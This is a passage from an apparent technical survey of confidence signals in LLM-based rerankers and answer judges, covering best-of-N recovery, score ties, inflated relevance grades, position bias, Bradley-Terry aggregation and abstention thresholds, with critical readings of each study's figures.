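At each position, the semantic signal compares the model's hidden state $h_p$ with $c$, the average representation of the user's earlier choices. It is high if the item fits these choices much better than the next item does. The attention signal uses $H_p$, the entropy of the model's attention over the $L$ input tokens. It is 1 if all the attention goes to one token and 0 if the attention is spread evenly. The output signal is the difference between the highest candidate probability at this position and the highest at the next.

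A further step turns each signal into a belief $b_p$ for every position and a remainder $o$ that stays unassigned. With $M$ positions,

$$b_p=\frac{e_p}{S},\qquad o=\frac{M}{S},\qquad S=\sum_{p=1}^{M}(e_p+1)$$

For five positions with signals of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, $S$ is 6. The beliefs are 0.10, 0.05, 0.02, 0 and 0, and 0.83 remains unassigned. With 20 positions and signals of at most 1, no belief can exceed 1/21, or about 0.05, so this step produces low values again.

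Two signals $A$ and $B$ combine as follows, where $r=1-o$ is the reliability of a signal and $C$ measures how far the two put their beliefs on different positions:

$$b_p=\frac{r^Ar^B\,b^A_pb^B_p+r^A\,b^A_po^B+r^B\,b^B_po^A}{1-C}$$

A position gains most when both signals support it, and a signal that leaves much unassigned has less effect on the result. The third signal is added in the same way.

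The position weighting then raises the values near the top of the list. $N_p=1/\log_2(p+1)$ is the weight of position $p$ in nDCG, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learned:

$$\hat b_p=\sigma(\beta\,b_pN_p+\gamma)$$

Training pushes the confidence at the position of the user's actual choice towards $N_p$, which is 1 in first place and 0.5 in third. A formula that ignored all three signals and always returned $N_p$ would meet this target perfectly, even though it would give every list the same confidences. Part of the variation that the weighting adds therefore reflects only the position.

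For the final order, the system multiplies each item's confidence by its share of the model's output scores $l$:

$$s_p=\hat b_p\cdot\frac{\exp(l_p)}{\sum_q\exp(l_q)}$$

If confidence were the same for every candidate, it would not change the ranking here, just as it would not in any weighted sort. A second part of the training loss pushes the score of the user's choice above those of the other candidates.

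The table gives nDCG@5 for Qwen2.5 with and without these steps.

| Dataset | Model's own ranking | With combined signals | With position weighting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.397 | 0.401 | 0.424 |
| Amazon (groceries) | 0.452 | 0.463 | 0.513 |
| Steam (games) | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.611 |

The position weighting provides more than four fifths of the gain on every dataset, and the three signals alone add at most 0.011. The absolute scores may also be unreliable. Each list of 20 candidates contains the user's choice, so a full ranking must include it among the first 20, but the reported share of rankings that do is only 69% to 88% for Qwen2.5.

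The researchers also used Kendall's $\tau$ to check whether lists with higher confidence have a higher nDCG@5. With Qwen2.5, *EviRank* reached 0.158 on films, 0.266 on groceries and 0.313 on games. The best of three simpler measures (stated confidence, agreement between runs and label probability) reached 0.148, 0.232 and 0.214. With Llama 3, however, stated confidence did about as well as *EviRank* on groceries and games. Most of the information seems to come from the attention signal. On films, it reached 0.151 by itself, compared with 0.143 for the semantic signal and 0.129 for the output signal.

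### Training, access and cost

| Method | Training or tuning | Access to the model | Generated text for ten candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCR | three thresholds | text only | 110 answers, plus comparisons |
| CAR | two thresholds | text only | 10 or 110 answers, plus comparisons |
| LODESTAR | a fixed text, trained on labelled passages | token probabilities | 10 answers |
| Explain then Rank | a BERT ranker, trained on graded documents | text only | up to 200 explanations, twice that with reasons for and against |
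| EviRank | confidence weighting, trained on users' choices | hidden states, attention and output scores | one ranked list |

LCR and CAR work with any commercial service that returns text, but they need far more calls than a yes-or-no reranker, which makes one call per document. For ten documents, they need ten answers with each document and ten with the query alone, or 110 in total. If the ten answers to each input agree, grouping them takes nine comparisons per input, each run in both directions, which adds 198 short calls. CAR stops after the first ten answers if the model is confident enough without a document. Otherwise, a query with 100 candidates requires 1,010 answers.

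Yu and colleagues consider their method too slow for live search and suggest training a smaller model to imitate it. *EviRank* requires a model whose internals are open. Although its three signals come from a single pass through the model, the full procedure took 9.9 seconds per list, versus 0.5 for the model's ordinary ranking.

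## Judges that score answers: inflated scores, ties and picking the best of several

Language models also judge finished answers. In best-of-N selection, a system generates several answers to one prompt, a judge scores each answer separately, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores within that prompt matters. If several answers share the highest score, the system usually picks one at random.

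Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives the example of four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the first. A judge that gives all four the same score leaves the choice to chance, for an average quality of about 0.74. Recovery is the share of this possible gain that a judge captures:

$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{q_{\text{judge}}-q_{\text{random}}}{q_{\text{best}}-q_{\text{random}}}$$

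Suppose the judge gives the first two answers 90 points each and the other two 85. A random pick between the first two has an average quality of 0.80, so recovery is (0.80 − 0.7425) / (0.90 − 0.7425) = 0.37.

### A test on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four answers from similar models: two from Llama 3.3 70B, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 405B. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. Landesberg treated the reference score already in the data for each answer as its true quality.

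| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the reference, all answers | 0.47 |
| Correlation with the reference, within prompts | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers to one prompt with the same score | 66.5% |
| Best answer chosen (chance: 25%) | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

This judge captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, even though many teams would accept its overall correlation of 0.47. Part of the shortfall may come from the reference scores, which are only a proxy for quality. Two of the four answers come from the same model with the same instructions, so some differences in their reference scores may be noise, which no judge could predict.

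### Why a respectable correlation can hide poor choices

The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores after subtracting each prompt's average from each set of scores separately. The overall correlation also includes agreement about those averages, which doesn't help in choosing among the answers to one prompt. Confidence that varies only between questions doesn't help with that choice either.

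Differences between prompts make up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference. These shares determine how much each kind of agreement adds to the overall correlation:

$$r=r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{0.74\cdot 0.81}+r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{0.26\cdot 0.19}$$

The measured correlations of 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts imply a correlation of 0.53 between prompt averages. Differences between prompts then contribute 0.41 of the overall correlation, and differences within prompts contribute only 0.06. With the same variances, a judge whose scores didn't track the differences within prompts at all would still have an overall correlation of 0.41, and one whose scores tracked them perfectly would reach only 0.63.

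Easy comparisons inflate the correlation further. The data also include a deliberately bad fifth answer to each prompt, and adding it raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the four similar answers.

The overall correlation is a poor guide to recovery across datasets. On 512 mathematics prompts with answers that were either right or wrong, the correlation was only 0.38, but recovery was 30%. Landesberg also ran a pilot of the most common use, in which one model generates all four answers. In the pilot, the correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2%, though the exact recovery is uncertain because there were only 24 prompts.

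On a single dataset, the overall correlation can still help to choose a judge. Landesberg had five judges score the answers to 500 of the Arena prompts:

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation, within prompts | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
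| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

The five judges rank in the same order by overall correlation as by recovery. When they are ranked by correlation within prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini swap places. GPT-5.2 does far better than the others, so GPT-5's weak result is poor evidence of how the strongest judges of late 2026 perform.

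### Ties at the top

GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores. It gave tied scores to two thirds of the pairs, compared with 16% in the reference, and for 99% of prompts at least two answers shared the top score. On pairs where neither GPT-5 nor the reference had a tie, the two agreed 67.6% of the time.

Landesberg estimates the cost of the ties by comparing the result with an ideal case. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution and the judge's score is

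$$S=\rho\,O+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

where $O$ is the quality, $Z$ is random noise on the same scale and $\rho$ is the correlation within prompts. An answer with score $s$ then has an expected quality of $\rho s$. The highest of several scores is on average as large as the highest of as many qualities, so the chosen answer captures a share $\rho$ of the possible gain. A correlation of 0.27 would give a recovery of 27%, and GPT-5 reached 21%. Ties and other departures from the ideal account for the missing six points. But ties also weaken the correlation itself, so their full cost is probably larger.

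The number of score levels seems to matter less than how unevenly the judge uses them. In a simulation by Landesberg, recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. Rounding GPT-5's actual scores to 20 levels unsurprisingly changed nothing, since they already took only about 20 values.

A judge that gives two answers the same score can often still choose between them when it sees them together. Landesberg showed GPT-5 both answers and asked which was better. Of the pairs, 3,662 had tied in the separate scores but not in the reference. GPT-5 made a choice on 97.9% of these, and 78.5% of its choices were right. Over 7,000 pairs, recovery rose from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2% with direct comparison. The figures include 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer.

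This advantage did not carry over to choosing among four answers. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% with all six comparisons per prompt, against 26.2% with separate scores. For GPT-5, it was 68.6% against 79.8%. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts.

Breaking ties is of little use if noise determines the winner. Averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99% to 29%, but accuracy on those 500 prompts rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescaling the scores using answer length also broke ties. On average across the five judges, it raised recovery by 2.6 percentage points but lowered agreement on the untied pairs by 3.7 points.

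### Scores that bunch near the maximum

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Girrbach, Su and colleagues found the same pattern in twelve other judges. They used 5,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer according to GPT-4. On a scale from 1 to 10, Qwen2.5 70B gave even the worse answers an average score between 7 and 8. The table shows how often three of the judges scored the better answer higher, gave both the same score, or scored the worse one higher. The last column counts half of the ties as right, the expected result of breaking them at random.

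| Judge and scale | Right | Tied | Wrong | Right after random tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, 1 to 5 | 50% | 43% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 1 to 10 | 61% | 27% | 12% | 75% |
| Qwen3 32B, 1 to 5 | 37% | 51% | 12% | 63% |
| Qwen3 32B, 1 to 10 | 50% | 28% | 22% | 64% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 17% | 69% | 14% | 51% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34% | 34% | 32% | 51% |

The longer scale halves InternLM2.5's ties, but the resolved ties become wrong choices as often as right ones. Llama gains a little. The best scale for choosing may differ from the best scale for matching human scores. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that agreement with people was closest on a 0-to-5 scale and weakest on a 0-to-10 scale.

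Expected scores, computed from the token probabilities as for graded relevance labels, can separate answers that get the same written score, but they do not always rank answers better. Girrbach and colleagues tested them on 22 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, with a ranking by GPT-5 mini as the reference. Using expected scores instead of written ones raised the rank correlation with the reference from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.38 to 0.42 for Phi-4, but lowered it from 0.40 to −0.15 for Qwen3 14B.

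High scores alone don't prove that a judge is too generous. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini gave the maximum score of 5 in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations, but it was grading its own answers, many of which were right. On two tests with checkable answers, its scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.913. The judge scored only one answer per question, so this figure doesn't show how well it would choose between answers to the same question.

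The scale affected which scores GPT-5 mini used. When Kim and colleagues set a range from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave a round 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, so most of its scores were below the maximum even though the answers hadn't changed. Judges also differ in how tightly their scores cluster. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that, on research-level mathematics, two Qwen3 judges gave most solutions close to 10 out of 10, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models used much more of the scale.

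### Passages rated above their relevance

Judges can also inflate scores when they label passages for a search evaluation. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters labelled passages from the 2019 and 2020 TREC tracks, once as relevant or not and once with the four TREC grades from 0 to 3. The table shows how often each model's label was above or below the human one, with 2019 first and 2020 second in each cell.

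| Model | Too high, two labels | Too high, four grades | Too low, four grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.8% / 18.6% | 49.7% / 51.1% | 12.2% / 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.8% / 44.8% | 61.8% / 66.5% | 8.4% / 5.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.5% / 22.3% | 54.2% / 55.1% | 10.5% / 7.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.6% / 23.4% | 47.0% / 44.6% | 10.3% / 6.6% |

On a four-grade scale, the models graded about half or more of all passages higher than humans did. Including the passages they underrated, the models' grades averaged 0.46 to 0.90 above the human grades. Most of these errors were mild. The models often called an irrelevant passage somewhat relevant but rarely gave it the top grade.

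These ratios make some of the models look more lenient than they are. A passage with the lowest grade can only be overrated, and more than half of the TREC passages have that grade, so even random mistakes would mostly be overratings. With two labels, Llama overrated 18.8% of the 2019 passages and underrated 11.1%. If about a quarter of the passages are relevant, Llama accepted about 25% of the irrelevant passages but missed more than 40% of the relevant ones. By the same calculation, Gemma accepted half of the irrelevant passages and missed about 15% of the relevant ones, so it is clearly lenient.

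Part of the inflation comes from passages sharing words with the query. Yu and colleagues added one sentence to the start of passages that both people and the models had labelled irrelevant. When the sentence was the query itself, such as "do goldfish grow", Gemma gave most of the passages the top grade. Mistral and Qwen3 were much less affected. When the sentence answered the query without using its words, most of the models gave a grade of 1 or 2. A judge that rewards repeated query words makes the same mistakes as BM25, so it is least useful for the passages that BM25 ranks too high.

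The models were about equally confident in right and wrong labels, with confidence measured as the probability of the label they wrote. For passages the models graded relevant (2 or 3), average confidence was between 0.90 and 0.99 when people agreed with the grade and between 0.87 and 0.99 when people disagreed. The largest difference between these averages for any model and year was 0.038, and Gemma in 2019 was slightly more confident in its wrong labels than in its right ones. For passages graded irrelevant, the differences were at most 0.05.

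Comparing two passages gave a similar result. When a model preferred the same passage in both orders, its average confidence was 0.974 to 0.989 for right choices and 0.946 to 0.981 for wrong ones. In 24% to 45% of pairs, swapping the order changed which passage the model preferred. In about three quarters of these pairs, the model's confidence was above 0.95 both times.

Yu and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a useful sign of reliability. Their figures support this for a fixed cutoff such as 0.95. But confidence could still rank right labels above wrong ones. Averages cannot rule this out, and the study doesn't report AUROC, which would settle the question.

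### Stated probabilities against token probabilities

Token probabilities are near 1 for right and wrong verdicts alike. Landesberg tested whether a judge's stated confidence is any better by comparing the two on 490 pairs of answers. To get the stated probability, the prompt asked, "What is the probability that Response A is better than Response B?" To get the token probability, Landesberg made the judge answer "A" or "B" and took the probability of "A". The table groups the pairs by these values and shows how often A was the better answer.

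| Probability that A is better | Average stated | A won | Average token probability | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average gap between probability and outcome is 0.12 for the stated values and 0.27 for the token probabilities. These averages count every row equally, regardless of how many pairs it contains. Most token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gaps are 0.29 and 0.37, so weighting the rows by their number of pairs would probably increase the average gap for token probabilities.

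The stated values also separated the clear cases better. A won 12% of the pairs in the lowest group and 76% in the highest, compared with 31% and 61% for token probabilities. The stated values were unreliable in the middle. Those between 0.6 and 0.8 averaged 0.69, but A won only 46% of those pairs, compared with 53% in the group below. If the 0.6 to 0.8 group contained 50 pairs, the standard error would be about seven percentage points, so chance could explain the difference between 46% and 53%, but probably not the gap between 46% and 69%.

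Landesberg suggests that asking for a probability makes the model deliberate, but the prompt allowed only a number and no written reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the two methods measure different things. If a model gives A a 60% chance of winning and always names the likelier winner, it will write "A" with a probability of 1. That token probability measures how firmly the model has settled on its choice, which can be far from the chance that the choice is right.

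So stated confidence is not always the worse signal, but it isn't always the better one either. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, studied judges that check claims against a source text. When GPT-4.1-mini returned its verdicts in a structured data format, at least 99.4% of the token probabilities were above 0.999, and on three public datasets they separated right from wrong verdicts with an AUROC of only 0.37 to 0.52. On four of the company's own checks, the same model's token probabilities did much better, and they beat stated confidence on three:

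| Check | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an attribution? | 0.912 | 0.851 |
| Is the attribution accurate? | 0.716 | 0.632 |
| Is the skill relevant? | 0.840 | 0.610 |
| Does the text promise too much? | 0.602 | 0.735 |

The first and last rows are weak evidence because the judge was right on 98.7% and 96.0% of about 476 cases, leaving roughly 6 and 19 errors to detect. The other two rows have more than 50 errors each, and token probabilities do better in both. Qi and colleagues measured discrimination, whereas Landesberg's 0.12 and 0.27 measure calibration, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

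Whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), five open models answered factual questions and stated their confidence, which had an average AUROC of 0.702. The token probabilities of the same answers had an AUROC of 0.757 when computed after the prompt that produced the answers, but only 0.568 after the question alone. This change alone reversed which signal was better in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

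Agreement between repeated verdicts doesn't reliably beat stated confidence either. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on pairs of answers. When one answer was correct and the other wrong, Llama 70B's stated confidence was better calibrated (ECE 0.131) than its agreement over ten runs (0.208). When the right choice depended on human preference, Qwen 32B's agreement was better calibrated (0.083) than its stated confidence (0.194). On an easy benchmark, one judge's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.007, but Radharapu and colleagues point out that high confidence looks well calibrated when nearly every verdict is right.

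Some evidence suggests that stated confidence also helps with relevance labels. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), models graded TREC passages under eleven instructions, ten of which assigned them a personality, and rated their confidence in each grade. A classifier then used these outputs to predict the human grade. With GPT-4o-mini, adding the eleven confidence ratings to the eleven grades raised agreement with the human grades, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), from 0.321 to 0.364. With DeepSeek-V3, it rose only from 0.363 to 0.376. The classifier learned from human labels, so it could use differences between high ratings that a fixed cutoff would miss.

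## Judges that compare pairs: answer order, reliability and abstaining

A system that ranks more than two answers by comparing them in pairs has to combine many verdicts, and the judge's confidence in each verdict can affect the ranking.

### From comparisons to a ranking

The Bradley-Terry model is a standard way to combine them. It gives each answer $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

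$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

If answers A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 0, A beats B with a probability of 0.73, B beats C with 0.88 and A beats C with 0.95. In practice the calculation runs the other way. The system has the judge's probabilities $p_{ij}$ and looks for the strengths that fit them best. As Qian, Sun and colleagues show in *Who can we trust?* (2026), the best fit makes each answer's total in the model equal to its total from the judge:

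$$\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}=\sum_{j\neq i}P(i\succ j)$$

If the judge has compared every pair, the model always assigns a higher strength to the answer whose probabilities add up to a larger total, so it ranks the answers in the same order as their totals.

If the judge picks the same winners but reports 0.95 every time, the fitted strengths are about 4.6, 2.3 and 0. The order is still A, B, C, but A's narrow win over B now counts as much as B's clear win over C. The model is only counting wins, so the strengths no longer show which two answers are close.

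Counting wins fails when the judge contradicts itself. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with 0.95 confidence, every answer has a total of 0.95 + 0.05 = 1, so all three get the same strength. Varied confidence could break this cycle. With 0.95 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C and 0.55 for C over A, the totals are 1.40 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.75 for C. This ranks the answers A, B, C, overriding the judge's preference for C over A because its other two preferences are stronger.

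Extreme probabilities need not ruin a ranking. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, had models compare European parties by which is further to the right and built a Bradley-Terry scale from the results. Token probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99 in 74% of cases for GPT-6 Luna, used here as an ordinary chat model, and in 16% for Qwen3.8 27B. Jev's scale agreed with human placements clearly better than Qwen's but not clearly better than Luna's, so Luna's extreme probabilities did not visibly harm its ranking. The models may also differ in how much they know about the parties, so this is weak evidence about confidence itself.

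### When the place decides the winner

Many judges favor the answer in one position, either first or second. Suppose a judge slightly prefers A to B, by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, but adds 3 for whichever answer comes first. With A first, the log-odds for A are 3.5, a probability of 0.97. With B first, the verdict reverses with nearly the same confidence, because the log-odds for B are 2.5, a probability of 0.92.

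Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-RankFusion*, measured order preference in models from 2024 and earlier. The models compared all pairs among BM25's top 100 passages for each 2019 TREC query, in both orders. Every passage appeared equally often in each place, so a model without an order preference would have equal average logits for "A" (the first passage) and "B" (the second). Mixtral's average logits correspond to a probability of more than 0.99 for the first passage, and Llama 3 70B's to 0.96 for the second. GPT-4 was nearly neutral, with 0.54 for the second.

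The researchers counted a pair as a tie if swapping the passages changed the winner, and then checked all 161,700 possible triples for contradictions. Only 10 to 105 triples per query, depending on the model, were true cycles. Another 4,100 or more were inconsistent because of ties, for example when a model tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C. Order effects therefore caused far more of the inconsistency in these rankings than cycles did.

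When a sorting procedure works by swapping neighbours, tied passages stay where they are, so a relevant passage can get stuck near the bottom. With this procedure, Llama 3 8B reached an nDCG@10 of 0.654 when sorting started from BM25's order and 0.415 when it started from the reverse. GPT-4's score fell from 0.720 to 0.677. With heapsort, which compares passages in a different sequence, reversing the starting order lowered no model's score by more than 0.031.

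Zeng and colleagues have two remedies for order effects. They add a solved example to the prompt in which the same passage wins in both places, and they average the log-odds from the two orders. If $\delta_{ij}$ is the log-odds for $i$ when $i$ comes first, and $\delta_{ji}$ the log-odds for $j$ when $j$ comes first, the corrected preference for $i$ is

$$\frac{\delta_{ij}-\delta_{ji}}{2}$$

For the judge with the bonus of 3, this gives (3.5 − 2.5)/2 = 0.5, which is the original preference and corresponds to a probability of 0.62. The paper calls this step calibration, but the step corrects only for answer order and doesn't measure how often the judge is right.

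Averaging alone raised nDCG@10 for all seven models, by 0.013 to 0.042. The example alone helped five models and hurt two. It gave GPT-4 a strong preference for the first passage, although GPT-4's ranking still improved. Using both together raised Llama 3 8B from 0.654 to 0.715 and GPT-4 from 0.720 to 0.748. Merging the rankings of six models by position added another 0.001 to 0.008 over the best single model, but it required running all six.

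Some newer judges still often change their verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped, while others rarely do. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries reversed 24% of verdicts by GPT-OSS 120B and 53% by DeepSeek-V3.1. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), Li, Miao and colleagues swapped the answers in 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, a general preference benchmark, and 350 from JudgeBench, where one answer is right and the other subtly wrong. GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict on 1.5% of the RewardBench pairs and 0.9% of the JudgeBench pairs, and Jev on 3.7% and 11.1%.

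Judges also differ in their confidence in verdicts that reverse when the answers are swapped. Confidence in the original order was 0.9 or more for none of GPT-6's 23 reversals and only 3 of Jev's 95, compared with 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 64% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 70% of Qwen3.5 27B's. Averaging both orders helps most for judges that had high confidence in the verdicts they reversed. It raised the AUROC of confidence from 0.692 to 0.833 for Qwen3.5 and from 0.817 to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but left Jev's almost unchanged.

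A judge may also reverse its verdict for reasons unrelated to answer order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that hosted judges can change their verdicts when given the same request twice, even at a temperature of 0. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ruled this out for four small judges that they ran on their own machines. Repeating 100 requests changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47.

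Swapping the order of the answers reversed 32% to 50% of verdicts on the full set of 534 JudgeBench pairs. In each reversal, one of the two verdicts is wrong, so asking twice exposes errors that one confident verdict would not show. But when the verdict stayed the same, it was right only 60% to 69% of the time.

Shaik and colleagues also tried to predict, from one answer order alone, whether a verdict would reverse when the answers were swapped. A predictor that combined stated confidence, the verdict's logits, answer length and the choice itself reached an AUROC of 0.776 for Qwen3 8B but 0.508 for Llama 3.1 8B, barely better than chance. Probes on the hidden states reached 0.850 and 0.621, respectively.

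### Overconfident judges, alone and combined

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on the 350 JudgeBench pairs. They measured confidence as the number the model stated, as the share of votes in ten runs and, where available, as a token probability. The table shows six of the models, with accuracy from the runs that used stated confidence.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten votes | ECE, token probability |
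|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 77.4% | 0.118 | 0.130 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.451 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 0.474 | 0.543 | 0.535 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 0.742 | 0.689 | 0.646 |

Mistral Nemo's confidence was almost uniformly high. Of its verdicts, 89% fell in the paper's extreme confidence ranges, above 90 or below 10, and 19.6% of those were correct, about the same as its accuracy on all pairs.

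An accuracy of 20% is strange for a choice between two answers, since random guessing would get 50%. A verdict may have counted as right only if the judge chose correctly in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first answer would score 0. Part of the measured overconfidence would then be an order effect, because a judge can be right to be 70% sure of a single verdict and still choose correctly in both orders much less often.

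Tian and colleagues propose a new measure, the TH-Score, because a system acts mainly on very high or very low confidence. It uses only the cases with a confidence above 90 or below 10 and combines their accuracy with their share of all cases:

$$\text{TH-Score}=\bigl(e^{\text{accuracy}-0.5}-1\bigr)\times\text{percentage}$$

GPT-4.1 has 38% of its verdicts in these ranges, and 83.5% of those are correct. Its accuracy on all pairs was only 63.1%, so its confidence was informative as well as too high. The formula gives a score of 15.1, but the paper prints 7.55, and the paper's other scores are also about half of what the formula gives.

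However, the TH-Score can reward uniform confidence. Under its formula, a judge that reports 95 for every verdict and is right 80% of the time scores 35. A judge that reports 95 for only half of its verdicts, and is right on 90% of those, scores 25, even though only this second judge's confidence helps separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

Combining the judges improved accuracy. A simple majority vote was right on 80.0% of pairs, with an ECE of 0.108. Weighting the votes by stated confidence left accuracy at 80.0%, as one would expect if most of the weights are similar. Using weights based on entropy raised it to 81.7%.

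The paper's own method gives all the verdicts and their explanations to another model, the fuser, which makes the final choice. With Qwen3 235B as the fuser, accuracy was 86.3% and the ECE was 0.064. Qwen3 overruled the majority correctly 34 times and wrongly 12 times. GPT-4o in the same role overruled it correctly 6 times and wrongly 112 times, and accuracy was 49.7%.

Seven of the twelve fusers did worse than the plain vote, so the gain depends on picking the right fuser. Even the best fuser did little better than a single strong judge. DeepSeek-R1, asked ten times and judged by its majority answer, reached 85.4%, three pairs fewer than the best fuser, with an ECE of 0.072.

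### Accepting only the safer verdicts

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets the judge abstain and sets the cutoff for accepting a verdict so that, on average, the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen target.

The judge first compares the answers in both orders. If $p_{\text{fwd}}$ is the probability it gives A when A comes first and $p_{\text{rev}}$ the probability it gives A when B comes first, SCOPE averages the two and computes the entropy of the result:

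$$\bar p=\frac{p_{\text{fwd}}+p_{\text{rev}}}{2},\qquad H=-\bar p\ln\bar p-(1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 if the judge is certain of the same answer in both orders and 0.69 if the average probability is 0.5. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.97 in one order and 0.93 in the other, the average is 0.95 and the entropy is 0.20. The judge with the first-place bonus gives A 0.97 and 0.08, so the average is 0.52 and the entropy is 0.69.

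The cutoff $\lambda$ comes from pairs for which people have already chosen the better answer. With $e_i$ as 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and $\alpha$ as the target error rate, SCOPE takes the largest cutoff for which

$$\sum_{i:\,H_i\leq\lambda}(e_i-\alpha)\leq -1$$

At a target of 0.10, this allows one error for every ten accepted verdicts, minus one. The missing error is a safety margin for the next, unseen case, which can add at most 0.9 to the sum. Suppose three possible cutoffs give these results on the labelled pairs:

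| Entropy cutoff | Verdicts accepted | Errors among them | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 60 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 130 | 13 | 12 |

SCOPE sets the cutoff at 0.40. A cutoff of 0.55 would give an error rate of exactly 10% but leave no margin. On new pairs, the system accepts the verdict with an entropy of 0.20 and abstains on the one with an entropy of 0.69.

Asking a judge to compare each pair in both orders can make even uniform confidence useful. If the judge always gives its choice a probability of 0.95, the entropy of the averaged probabilities is 0.20 nats when it picks the same answer both times and 0.69 when it doesn't. If the judge never reverses itself, though, the entropy is the same for every pair.

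Badshah and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on three benchmarks, with 2,000 pairs from each. They used half of the pairs to set the cutoff and half to test it, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. With a target error rate of 0.10, the average error rate was between 0.097 and 0.099 in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Accepting every verdict with a token probability above 0.9 instead kept 81% to 97% of verdicts but missed the target in eleven of the twelve combinations, with error rates of up to 0.251.

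SCOPE accepted 25% of Qwen2.5 7B's verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chat conversations, and 98% of Qwen2.5 32B's on RewardBench. The paper's headline figure, up to 2.4 times as many accepted verdicts, comes from the MT-Bench result. The baseline there is a cutoff on token probabilities from one answer order, with no safety margin. In the other eleven combinations of judge and benchmark, SCOPE accepted between 0.88 and 1.45 times as many verdicts as the baseline. The two methods differ in both the signal and the cutoff rule, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

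Averaging over both answer orders raised the AUROC by only 0.025 on average compared with a single token probability. These judges' stated confidence was no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50, although other judges' stated confidence is more informative.

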